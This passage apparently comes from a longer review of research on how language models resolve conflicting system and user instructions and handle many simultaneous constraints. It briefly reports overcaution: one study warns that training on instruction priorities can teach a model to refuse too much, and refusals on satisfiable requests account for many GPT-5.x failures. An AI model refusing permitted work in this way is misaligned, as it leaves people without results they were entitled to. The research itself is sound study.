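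## When instructions conflict, what decides which one is followed?

In most models that researchers have tested, the official order of priority only partly decides which instruction a model follows. The outcome also depends on which instruction is easier to follow and where each one appears in the prompt. Some newer models follow the official order much more often, but not reliably.

### The intended order

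A chat model receives its prompt as a series of messages, each with a role. The company that builds an application usually writes the system message, which sets rules such as "answer only in English", and the application's users write the user messages. Some models, including OpenAI's, have a separate role for developer messages, which rank below the system message and above the user's. Tool messages contain text that the model has fetched, such as a web page. The model processes all of these messages as one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each message begins, so it has to learn from training that one role outranks another. Layered instructions are instructions from several roles, with a stated order of priority.

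OpenAI publishes its order of priority in its Model Spec. Under the spec's "chain of command", a model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that requires refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates fixed rules from defaults. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a roast, but cannot override the rule against helping to make a bomb. A commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the ranking, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user and guideline. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and if that does not settle the conflict, later ones override earlier ones.

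Conflict is different from dominance. Neuschwanstein and the coaster could both appear in one picture, so leaving out the coaster was a failure. If the system message asks for at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five, the model can follow only one of them, and a low pass rate for the other is not evidence that the model failed. The model should follow the instruction with higher priority. Testing this requires swapping the two instructions and checking that the answer changes, because a model that always writes ten sentences will be right half the time by luck.

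### Control Illusion

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, made this swap with six models from 2024. They combined 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of constraints that can't both hold:

- English only, or French only
- all capitals, or all lowercase
- at least 300 words, or fewer than 50
- at least 10 sentences, or fewer than 5
- include the words "awesome" and "need", or avoid them
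- use "like" at least 5 times, or fewer than 2 times

With each constraint taking priority in turn, that makes 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 cases. The constraint with priority went into the system message, and its rival went into the user message with the task. In one variation the system message repeated the task, and in another it added that the model must always follow the constraint. The researchers also ran everything with longer, more realistic wording. A program checked the answers and sorted them into three groups:

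- R1 = share that meet only the constraint with priority
- R2 = share that meet only the other one
- R3 = share that meet neither

The table gives percentages. The first three columns of figures are for the short wording, and the last column gives the average R1 over all the variations and both wordings.

| Model | One constraint, no conflict | R1, plain system message | R1, emphasised | R1, average |
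|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 40.8 |

Across both wordings, the models followed a constraint given alone 74.8% to 90.8% of the time, so they could do what the system message asked. A model that ignored both role and position would follow the two constraints about equally often, because each had priority in half the cases. An R1 of 7% or 10% therefore means the model favoured the user's constraint, unless it met neither constraint in most of its answers. But the user's message also came last, so the model may have favoured it because of its role, its position or both.

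Geng and colleagues define two further measures that leave out the answers in R3:

- Priority adherence = R1 / (R1 + R2)
- Constraint bias = (share following constraint 1 − share following constraint 2) / (share following constraint 1 + share following constraint 2)

Constraint bias measures a model's preference between two conflicting constraints. It is calculated from prompts that put both constraints in the user message, in both orders, without giving either one priority. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference.

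Suppose a model is given the language pair 200 times. When English has priority, in half of these, it writes 80 answers in English, 10 in French and 10 in a mixture. When French has priority, in the other half, it writes 30 in French, 60 in English and 10 in a mixture. R1 is (80 + 30) / 200 = 55%, R2 is (10 + 60) / 200 = 35%, and priority adherence is 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.61. This overall score is passable, but the model chose English in two-thirds of the decided cases where French had priority. If the same model writes 70% of its answers in English and 20% in French when neither has priority, its constraint bias towards English is (70 − 20) / (70 + 20) = 0.56, which explains why it often uses English even when French has priority.

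The bias in the real models was often stronger than 0.5. All six preferred lowercase to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and avoiding the keywords to including them. They differed on other pairs. For example, Qwen strongly favoured answers under 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured answers over 300 words.

Stating the priority in words helped, particularly when the prompt also labelled the constraints. In the last two columns below, the whole prompt is in the user message. It either tells the model to follow the first constraint, or labels them "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and tells the model to follow Constraint 1.

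| Model | R1, system message only | R1, rule without labels | R1, rule with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1 | 19.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 21.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2 | 37.4 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 45.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 40.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 46.9 | 75.1 |

The priority constraint came first whether or not the prompt used labels, so its position doesn't explain the gain from labelling. These models could apply a priority rule fairly well when the prompt spelled it out, but they hadn't learned to give the system message priority without one.

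Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four of the six conflict types, tested it on the other two, and repeated this until they had tested every type. The model improved on some types but not others, even though the training and test sets used the same 100 tasks. The training set was small, with about 3,000 conflicts among 20,000 ordinary examples, so the results are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with more data.

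### The easier instruction tends to win

In the three biases that all the models shared, the favoured constraint is the one closer to what the model would have written anyway. An ordinary blog post, for example, has more than ten sentences, is mostly in lowercase and doesn't contain "awesome". Geng and colleagues suggest this explanation for the lowercase bias, because lowercase is much more common in training text. You could check the other two by giving the models the 100 tasks with no constraints and counting how often their answers happened to meet each constraint.

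Which instruction Llama 3.1 8B follows depends a lot on the content of the conflict. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 41 pairs of conflicting constraints in several wordings. A simple classifier predicted whether the model would follow the system message or the user with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only the pair of constraints, which one was in the system message, and the style of wording.

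Vasileva (August 2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested conflicting instructions with no stated priority. Most of the study is about long lists of compatible constraints, but 444 of its requests are impossible to satisfy. One asks for an essay that never uses the letter "e" and includes the word "telephone". As expected, none of the 15 models passed any of these, so the table shows which constraint they gave up. It also shows how often they met each constraint when it was the only one.

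| Constraint that survived more often | Alone | In conflict | Constraint that lost | Alone | In conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include given words | 98% | 73–100% | Avoid a letter | 47% | 0–7% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 84–91% | Include numbers with a given sum | 49% | 0% |
| Alternate long and short sentences | 87% | 56% | Change sentence length in one direction only | 52% | 7% |
| Solve an ordering puzzle | 65% | 33% | Avoid a letter | 47% | 7% |
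| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 62% | Never repeat a word | 47% | 2% |

Vasileva describes several rules behind these results: concrete inclusion beats abstract avoidance, prohibition beats requirement, and natural structure beats imposed structure. For the last two rows, Vasileva suggests something like sunk cost, in which a model keeps the constraint that took more planning. But each of these two conflicts had only three prompts, and a simpler explanation fits every row of the table, which is that the models kept the constraint they met more often when it was given alone.

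This also explains why two studies appear to disagree. In *Control Illusion*, models preferred avoiding words to including them, but in Vasileva's tests they included a required word and dropped the instruction to avoid a letter. Avoiding "awesome" barely restricts an answer, whereas avoiding a common letter affects nearly every word. When Vasileva's models had to avoid a single word, they succeeded 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 93% of the time when it was part of an impossible request, where no other constraint was followed as often. So the models don't have a general preference for including things or for leaving them out.

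Models also consistently preferred including given words to avoiding a letter. When Vasileva hid that contradiction among two to six other constraints, models still included the words 82% to 89% of the time and followed the letter rule at most 4% of the time. But models may have dropped some of the other constraints partly because they are bad at following them. A model that meets a constraint only 47% of the time when nothing conflicts with it is likely to drop it in a conflict. *Control Illusion* largely avoids this problem because Geng and colleagues chose constraints that models follow well in isolation.

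### Does the first or the last instruction win?

Studies of position seem to disagree completely.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took long requests with many constraints and added one that contradicted an existing constraint. The models were more likely to follow the later of the two. This part of the study covered conflicts about content, keywords and phrases, with 100 requests for each.

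*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on lists of up to 20 business-like constraints, such as a given tone or short paragraphs, that were not chosen to conflict. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed the early constraints more often, and Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models the later ones. Vasileva shuffled lists of 2 to 12 compatible constraints and found that order had almost no effect. The correlation between a constraint's position and whether the model followed it averaged 0.029 in absolute value.

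The best-controlled test is from October 2026. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models short software tasks with contradictory instructions, such as two different capitalization styles for every field name. They kept the wording the same and changed only how the instructions arrived. Twelve of the models ran both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of decided cases. When the same lines arrived in separate messages, they followed the first in only 23% to 63%, and the later message had the advantage in 16 of the 26 configurations.

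| Study | Conflicting? | Constraints in the prompt | More likely to be followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | Many, with one contradiction | The later one |
| Laddha and colleagues, one message | Yes | Two | The earlier one |
| Laddha and colleagues, separate messages | Yes | Two | Depends on the model, often the later one |
| Purpura and colleagues | Not by design | 1 to 20 | Depends on the model |
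| Vasileva | No | 2 to 12 | Hardly any difference |

Conflict between instructions probably explains why some position effects are much larger than others. If two constraints are compatible, a model can meet both, and position only matters if it overlooks one. If they contradict each other and nothing else decides between them, position can determine which one the model follows. But conflict can't explain whether the earlier or later instruction wins, because He and colleagues and Laddha and colleagues both put contradictory instructions in one message and got opposite results. They used different models and different kinds of prompt. A contradiction at the end of a long request may look more like a change of mind than one between two adjacent lines. Nobody has run both kinds of prompt on the same models.

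In Vasileva's data, the small correlations changed sign with no clear relation to list length. They were positive for lists of 3 and 11 constraints and negative for lists of 5 and 10. However, the results aren't broken down by model, so models that favour early constraints could cancel out models that favour late ones.

List length may account for part of what Purpura and colleagues found. Their score for position 3 includes every list with at least three constraints, but their score for position 18 includes only lists with 18 or more. Nearly all the models did worse on lists of more than 15, so later positions would look worse even if position had no effect. This could partly explain why Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek followed early constraints better, but not why Mixtral, Gemini and Claude followed later ones better.

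OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the later of two explicit instructions at the same level above the earlier one. But OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, followed the earlier one in about three-quarters of the conflicts within a single message.

### Do newer models respect the order?

The scores in *Control Illusion* are now out of date, and no one appears to have published a rerun of its tests on the closed models of 2026. Other tests show large differences between models.

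Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight open models on their 41 pairs. With one constraint at a time, every model complied at least 94% of the time. In a conflict, the system message won between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. To isolate the effect of the role, they also put both constraints in one user message and calculated

system authority = share won by the system message − share won by the first constraint in a single user message

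| Model | System authority, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 |

Gemma 3's near-zero score makes sense because its chat format pastes the system message into the user's message. In the newer Gemma 4 family, the larger models followed the system message more.

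The comparison changes both the instruction's role and the message it appears in, so the Llama models' negative scores don't necessarily mean that they give system messages less weight. Laddha and colleagues found that splitting two lines into separate messages lowered the first one's share by 20 to 61 points, even when both had the user role. That effect alone could produce scores of −15 or −29. It also makes the positive scores more impressive, since the role had to outweigh it.

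Laddha and colleagues measured how often a system-level rule, sent first, beat a later instruction. It won 6% to 17% of the time in Qwen3 models, 12% to 42% in Qwen3.5 models, and 63% and 76% in the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the system above the developer and the developer above the user, which probably explains much of the gap. (These are shares of decided cases. Counting the times when gpt-oss did nothing, its figures fall to 35% and 51%.)

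They also sent the same rule either as a real system message or as a user message labeled as the operator's policy. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the real system message did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. Layout may explain this more than authority does, because these chat formats put the tool descriptions next to the rule, in the system or developer message. In output-format tasks, which needed no tools, no configuration showed the drop, and gpt-oss followed the real system-level message 11 to 14 points more often.

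Stating the priority explicitly works better in current models too. When each instruction had a number and lower numbers took priority, Qwen3.5 122B followed the rule in 76% of decided cases without reasoning and 95% with it.

OpenAI has since shown that developers can train models to follow these priorities more reliably. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on conflicts between roles and raised GPT-5-Mini's average over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of those benchmarks involve deliberate attacks, so the average isn't comparable with the results in *Control Illusion*, but the improvement suggests that the poor fine-tuning results there came from the method. *IH-Challenge* also warns that a model can learn to refuse too much instead of learning the priorities. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests system-user and user-tool conflicts separately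 and finds that leading models perform unevenly across the two. It concludes that respect for priority is a collection of behaviours rather than a single ability.

### Changing the winner inside the model

When a model follows the wrong instruction, its internal state may still contain usable information about the right one. Two studies tested this by changing that state while the model ran.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, start from the attention step. Each attention head takes an average of "value" vectors from the earlier tokens, weighted by attention, so one token's direct contribution to the score of a possible next word is

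contribution = attention weight × (value vector · output direction of that word)

The method, V-Steer, adds up these contributions separately for the system's instruction and the user's. In heads where the user's total is larger, it scales up the value vectors of the system's tokens and scales down those of the user's. For example, if the system's total is 0.2 and the user's is 0.6, doubling the system's value vectors and halving the user's changes the totals to 0.4 and 0.3. Unlike raising attention weights directly, scaling the value vectors doesn't take weight away from every other token.

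On the short prompts from *Control Illusion*, R1 rose from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 14.2% to 83.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The parameters stayed the same, so these models were already able to follow the system's constraint. However, like Magnet's corrections to colours, the method relies on outside help, because someone has to mark which words are the system's instruction and which are the conflicting one.

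V-Steer can impose any order of priority. Zeng and colleagues put two constraints in one user message, attributing one to a CEO and the other to an intern. Llama 3.1 8B followed the CEO's constraint 42.1% of the time, far more often than it had followed the system message. When they used V-Steer to favour the intern's constraint, the rate fell to 14.9%.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. The best classifier predicted which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow with 97% accuracy, 17 percentage points higher than a prediction based only on the constraints and wording. This isn't very surprising by itself, because the model is about to write its first word and its state must reflect what that word will be.

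They then added a direction from such classifiers to the model's state, using four of the conflicts. The average of four separate classifiers worked best, raising the rate at which the model followed the system instruction from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent answers. The direction that separated the two outcomes most cleanly reached only 15.6%, so a direction that predicts which instruction the model will follow doesn't necessarily control that outcome. The checks were also a little lenient. One steered answer passed even though it used the future tense, when the system instruction required the present and the user's required the past.

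### Do models point out the conflict?

When two instructions at the same level contradict each other, it is often most useful for the model to ask which one to follow. He et al. found that models could detect contradictions well when asked to look for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when it was given requests containing one or two conflicts without being asked to look for them, it mentioned the problem in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict 97.5% of the time.

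The open models that Laddha and colleagues tested commented even less often, flagging or hedging at most 2.9% of the decided conflicts between two instructions. Gemma 3 27B commented on 34% of the conflicts in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' test, but its system authority was close to zero, so noticing a conflict didn't lead it to favor the system instruction. In *Control Illusion*, by contrast, GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12% of its answers, and in those it followed the lower-priority constraint less than 1% of the time.

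Telling a model to check for conflicts makes it ask about them, but the model also asks when there are none. With such an instruction, the four models that He and colleagues tested asked for clarification in 82% to 96% of the requests that contained a conflict and in 22% to 53% of those that contained none.

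## When many constraints must hold at once, does one override the others?

Published tests suggest that one constraint usually doesn't override the others. When a request lists many compatible constraints, most failures seem to occur because each constraint has its own chance of failing and those chances add up. But the largest study of this question used a statistic that can't detect whether one constraint overrides another, so its averages could hide some pairs in which one does.

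### How small errors multiply

Suppose a model meets each of eight constraints 90% of the time, and failing one doesn't affect the others. Its per-constraint pass rate (the share of individual constraints satisfied) is 90%, but its joint pass rate (the share of answers that satisfy all their constraints) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Dominance could produce the same joint rate. The model might meet seven constraints every time but the eighth only 43% of the time, because one of the seven interferes with it. An intermediate possibility is that the constraints interfere with each other without any one dominating, so each gets harder to meet as the list grows, whatever else is on it.

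*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested ten language models with up to ten instructions for a piece of text and up to six for a piece of code. A formula that used only the number of instructions predicted the models' performance with an error of about 10%, even for combinations of instructions it hadn't been fitted to. The error would have been much larger if performance depended heavily on which instructions were combined, though a few pairs could still be especially hard to follow together.

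### One to twelve constraints

Vasileva built lists of 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types and tested 15 models from eight families. A typical request was for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", and with certain words included. Programs checked every constraint, and the software discarded lists that could not be satisfied, apart from the deliberately impossible requests described in the previous section.

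For a list of k constraints, this formula fits the average per-constraint rate:

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added constraint therefore leaves the rate at about 92% of what it was. Vasileva fitted the formula to lists of up to 8 constraints, and it predicted the results for lists of 9 to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The joint rate fell much faster.

| Constraints | Per-constraint rate | Joint rate |
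|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.5 did best, with a joint rate that first fell below 50% at seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but only the top two models reached that range before falling below 50%, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for "reliable". Even with a single constraint, only two models passed more than 90% of requests.

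Vasileva also points out that five or six is close to estimates of human working memory, without claiming a shared cause. The number probably says more about these particular constraints. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, used much simpler rules, each of which replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle 37 or 38 of these rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. (That is a per-replacement rate, so most whole texts would still contain a mistake.)

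Kutomanov's main complaint about earlier benchmarks is that longer lists may also contain harder instructions. Vasileva checked for this and found that the average difficulty of the constraints, measured by how often models met each one on its own, did not vary significantly with the length of the list.

That check counts against Vasileva's conclusion that failures accumulate without constraints interfering with each other. If each constraint had a fixed chance of failing, the per-constraint rate would stay at about 71% however long the list was, but it fell to 29%. Something about the longer lists made individual constraints harder to meet, so accumulation alone doesn't explain the failures.

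### Which constraints suffer most?

Some constraints lost much more than others. The table shows four that models almost always met when they were the only constraint.

| Constraint | Alone | Average over all list lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |

With each added constraint, the pass rate for structural constraints, such as exact counts of words, sentences or paragraphs, fell by about 7.3% of its original value. The rate for lexical constraints, which concern particular words or letters, fell by about 3.6%.

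Vasileva's explanation is that a model has to keep track of a count throughout the answer, but can include a required word once and move on. To test this, the study also gave partial credit, so a 48-word answer scores about 0.96 on a 50-word target even though it fails the constraint. The constraints with the largest gap between partial credit and pass rate tended to decline fastest (a correlation of −0.58). But a large gap could also mean that the target is very narrow. If other constraints change the answer slightly, it will miss an exact word count but probably still contain a required word.

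When a prompt contains a long list of constraints, models often include the required words but write the wrong number of paragraphs. The length of the list may cause this error, even though it looks a bit as if the required words override the paragraph count.

### Are the failures independent?

To look for interference between particular pairs, Vasileva used the φ coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes. For constraints A and B in the same answers,

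φ = [P(both pass) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

where P(A) and P(B) are their pass rates. φ is zero if the outcomes are independent, positive if the constraints tend to pass or fail together, and negative if one tends to pass when the other fails.

The average φ over 601 pairs of constraints was +0.067, and only one pair was below −0.05. The few high values had an obvious cause. For example, φ was 0.50 between a required number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, because an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both. Vasileva takes these results as evidence that pairs of constraints don't interfere with each other.

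But φ can't rule out dominance. Suppose B passes 90% of the time alone and 30% beside A, while A always passes. A dominates B, but φ is undefined because its formula divides by 1 − P(A), which is zero. Now suppose A passes 95% of the time, and B passes 30% of the time beside A whether or not A passed in that answer. A still dominates, but φ is zero. φ would be negative only if B passed more often in answers where A failed than in answers where A passed.

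φ can't measure dominance, because every answer used to calculate φ comes from a request with both constraints. Measuring dominance requires comparing answers to requests that include A with answers to requests that don't.

The claim of near-independence also needs care. If all outcomes were independent and had the same pass rate, the rate of meeting all eight constraints would be 0.407⁸, or less than 0.1%, but the measured rate was 5.7%.

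Averaging over unlike models explains part of the gap. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets 20%, their average is 50%, and squaring that gives a 25% chance of meeting two constraints at once. The true average is 34%, because the better model meets both constraints in 64% of requests and the worse one in 4%. For Vasileva's data, raising each model's rate at eight constraints to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

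Mixing easy and hard constraints at random slightly lowers the rate at which they all pass together. For example, if two constraints always pass and two pass 20% of the time, the average is 60%. Squaring that average gives a joint rate of 36% for a pair, but the actual average across the six possible pairs is only 31%. Mixing would raise the joint rate if easy constraints tended to appear together in the same requests. That may have happened to some extent, since the software rejected about 82% of the possible eight-constraint lists as incompatible.

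Small correlations between constraints can add up, because a list of eight constraints contains 28 pairs. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, a standard statistical model of such outcomes (the beta-binomial) would raise the estimate from 1.5% to about 2.7%, which is still less than half the measured rate.

Failures must also cluster within single models. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of the constraints in lists of six. If its failures were independent, it would have met all six about 40% of the time. It actually did so at least 50% of the time, since its rate of meeting every constraint first fell below 50% at seven constraints.

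Vasileva compared how often models satisfied every constraint at once with how often they would if each constraint passed or failed independently. The models beat this prediction by 26 points with one constraint and by 1 point with twelve. A single constraint has nothing to interact with, so the 26-point gap must come from the prediction itself, which seems to use pass rates averaged over lists of all lengths. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how far the failures depend on each other.

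### A test that could detect dominance

A better test would compare lists of the same length with and without A:

effect of A on B = pass rate of B in lists with A − pass rate of B in equally long lists without A

Keeping the length the same separates the effect of A from the effect of having more constraints. You would then calculate the effect of B on A the same way and look for pairs in which only one effect is strongly negative.

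Vasileva's data suit this test quite well, because the lists combine constraints in many ways. Any given pair would appear in only 0.16% of randomly drawn two-constraint lists, but in about 4% of eight-constraint lists. Because some combinations were rejected, adding A also changes which other constraints can be on the list, which complicates the test. And with 36 constraint types, there are 1,260 possible effects of one type on another. Some would look large by chance, so the strongest candidates would need the same three-prompt test as the castle and the coaster.

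### When the two rates nearly coincide

The gap between per-constraint and joint rates varies a lot between models, but not always because some models combine constraints better than others. These are overall rates for three of Vasileva's models.

| Model | Per-constraint rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% |

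Part of the match between DeepSeek's joint rate and its per-constraint rate comes from how they are averaged, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems that its answers met either every constraint or none. The joint rate counts each request once, while the per-constraint rate counts each constraint once, which gives requests with long lists more weight. DeepSeek met 81% of constraints when there was only one and about 12% when there were twelve, so the long lists lower its per-constraint average.

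The scoring also made constraints fail together. The models had to put their final answer between two tags. If the tags were missing, the programs checked the whole output, including any visible reasoning, and a page of reasoning will break most rules about length or format. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in 47% of its outputs and DeepSeek in 73%, while the Llama models always used them. Vasileva therefore calls the small gaps for Gemini and DeepSeek an artefact.

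Refusals have a similar effect, because an answer that only explains why the task is impossible fails most constraints at once. On satisfiable requests, refusals made up about half of the failures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5, and under 1% for Llama and Grok.

Most of the models also had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it starts its answer. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with that limit and second with 16,384 tokens. With a higher limit, DeepSeek's joint rate first fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. So some of the collapse that Vasileva measured comes from the test conditions and the models' tendency to refuse, and all of it could happen without one constraint overriding another.

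### Many concepts in one picture

Image models show a similar decline. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on prompts with one object and k further concepts, such as colours, sizes, textures or more objects. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and then answered one yes-or-no question per concept about each image. DALL·E 3, the best of the eight, got everything right in 83% of its images at k = 1 and 8% at k = 7.

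One of the longest prompts asked for "a tiny yellow sheep" on a heart-shaped highway, with a small corgi next to a piece of sushi. DALL·E 3 got six of the eight concepts right. It left out the highway, so the heart shape failed too. An acrostic and a sentence count are linked in the same way.

Even so, DALL·E 3's joint scores are close to what independent errors would produce. Those expected scores are in the last column, calculated as the share of concepts the model gets right raised to the power of k + 1, the total number of concepts.

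| Added concepts (k) | Concepts right | All concepts right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 83% | 85% |
| 3 | 83% | 50% | 47% |
| 7 | 71% | 8% | 6% |

The share of concepts rendered correctly fell as prompts got longer, so accumulation alone doesn't explain the failures either. This drop may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did so much worse on GenEval 2's ten-element prompts than its average success rates implied, since those averages covered prompts of every length. If every element is harder to get right in a long prompt, the model will get all ten right less often than the averages imply, even if no element overrides the rest.

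Vasileva compares image and text models using a factor of about 0.65 per added concept in ConceptMix and 0.922 per added constraint in text. But the image figure measures joint success while the text figure measures success on individual constraints, and the comparison gives a different result when both use the same measure.

| Test | Share of per-requirement rate kept with each addition | Share of joint rate kept with each addition |
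|---|---|---|
| Vasileva, average of 15 language models | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| ConceptMix, DALL·E 3 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The joint figure for text comes from Vasileva's fitted curve, and the joint figure for images is (0.08 / 0.83)^(1/6), since there are six steps from k = 1 to k = 7. The joint declines are almost identical, but DALL·E 3 declines slightly less on individual requirements.

That agreement depends on the judge and the image model. When another vision-language model judged the same kind of test, DALL·E 3's joint score fell from 90% to 18% as concepts were added, a factor of 0.76 per concept instead of 0.68. People also gave its images at k = 7 much higher scores than GPT-4o did, though Wu and colleagues suspect that these raters overlooked details in the longest prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the per-concept factor is about 0.89. Language models also judge text leniently. Kutomanov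 reports that for requests with ten instructions in *When Instructions Multiply*, a judge model gave a joint rate of 66%, while programs gave 21%.

Even a robust match wouldn't show that the two kinds of model fail for the same reason. If every part of a task has to be right and each has some chance of going wrong, the joint success rate falls roughly geometrically as the number of parts grows. The same is true of a string of old-fashioned Christmas lights, where one dead bulb puts out the whole string.

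The known causes of failure also partly differ. Missing tags, refusals and token limits cause some of the text failures. For images, Wu and colleagues point to the training data. In a sample of 1,000 LAION captions, 476 mentioned a colour, but only 24 mentioned a shape and 20 a spatial relation. Captions that named an object covered fewer than three kinds of concept on average, so a prompt with eight concepts asks for far more than the model usually saw in training. To show a common mechanism, you would have to find a change inside both kinds of model that alters both curves in the same way.

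Not all language models follow this kind of curve, either. Kutomanov describes a benchmark that asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. As the list grew, the share of words included fell exponentially for GPT-4o but in a straight line for GPT-4.1. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly.

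### Constraints added during a conversation

People often add requirements as a conversation goes on. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle this in conversations of four to ten user turns. The main part of the benchmark has 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints that a program can check. Each constraint stays in force after the user states it, and the benchmark scores only the model's final answer.

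The table shows averages for 14 models. The last column is calculated by raising each model's per-constraint rate to the power of the number of constraints and then averaging the results, which avoids the problem of mixing unlike models.

| Constraints | Per-constraint rate | Joint rate | Joint rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | – |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% | 17% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% | 6% |

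Here the per-constraint rate doesn't fall, so the decline in the joint rate looks much more like pure accumulation than it did in Vasileva's tests. All 14 models met every constraint at once somewhat more often than they would if failures were independent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making all their constraints harder to meet, which causes failures to cluster.

The flat per-constraint rate may be partly due to how the tasks were selected. A task was kept only if a strong model met all its constraints in at least one of up to eight attempts. A set of three constraints is less likely to pass that filter than a single one, so the constraints in longer lists may be individually easier, which would hide any difficulty added by combining them.

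The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, and models met constraints from the opening turn about as often as those given just before the final answer. So forgetting doesn't explain the failures, at least in conversations of up to ten turns.

Many of the failures were narrow. In one conversation, the user asked for a poem in which an unquoted explanation followed every quoted phrase. Two turns later, the user added that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the earlier rule and got two of the three links between sentences right. The answer failed because the other link went from "sea" to "Sea-light". If the earlier rule had overridden the later one, the model would hardly have gotten two links right.

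Another 1,471 tasks have requirements that need judgment, such as keeping up a persona or writing for a certain audience. Models met about 91% of these requirements individually, but the joint rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5% because tasks averaged nearly seven requirements. On the 24 longest tasks, with 15 to 20 requirements each, the average joint rate was 28%. It would have been about 9% if failures were independent, so failures tended to cluster in the same tasks. Some of that clustering could come from the judges, which graded most of a task's requirements in a single pass.

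### When the constraints beat the task

All these tests compare constraints with one another. A constraint can also override the task itself, as in the answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Vasileva's programs wouldn't detect this, because they don't check the essay's quality. One constraint required sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, such as 8, 10, 12, 10, 8. When Llama 3.1 405B passed, it had usually copied its earlier sentences in reverse order.

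*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight models solved maths problems while including between 1 and 16 required keywords. There was a gap between how well the models followed the keyword rule and how well they solved the problems. Longer instructions alone barely lowered performance, so the drop in performance came from the constraints rather than the prompt's length.

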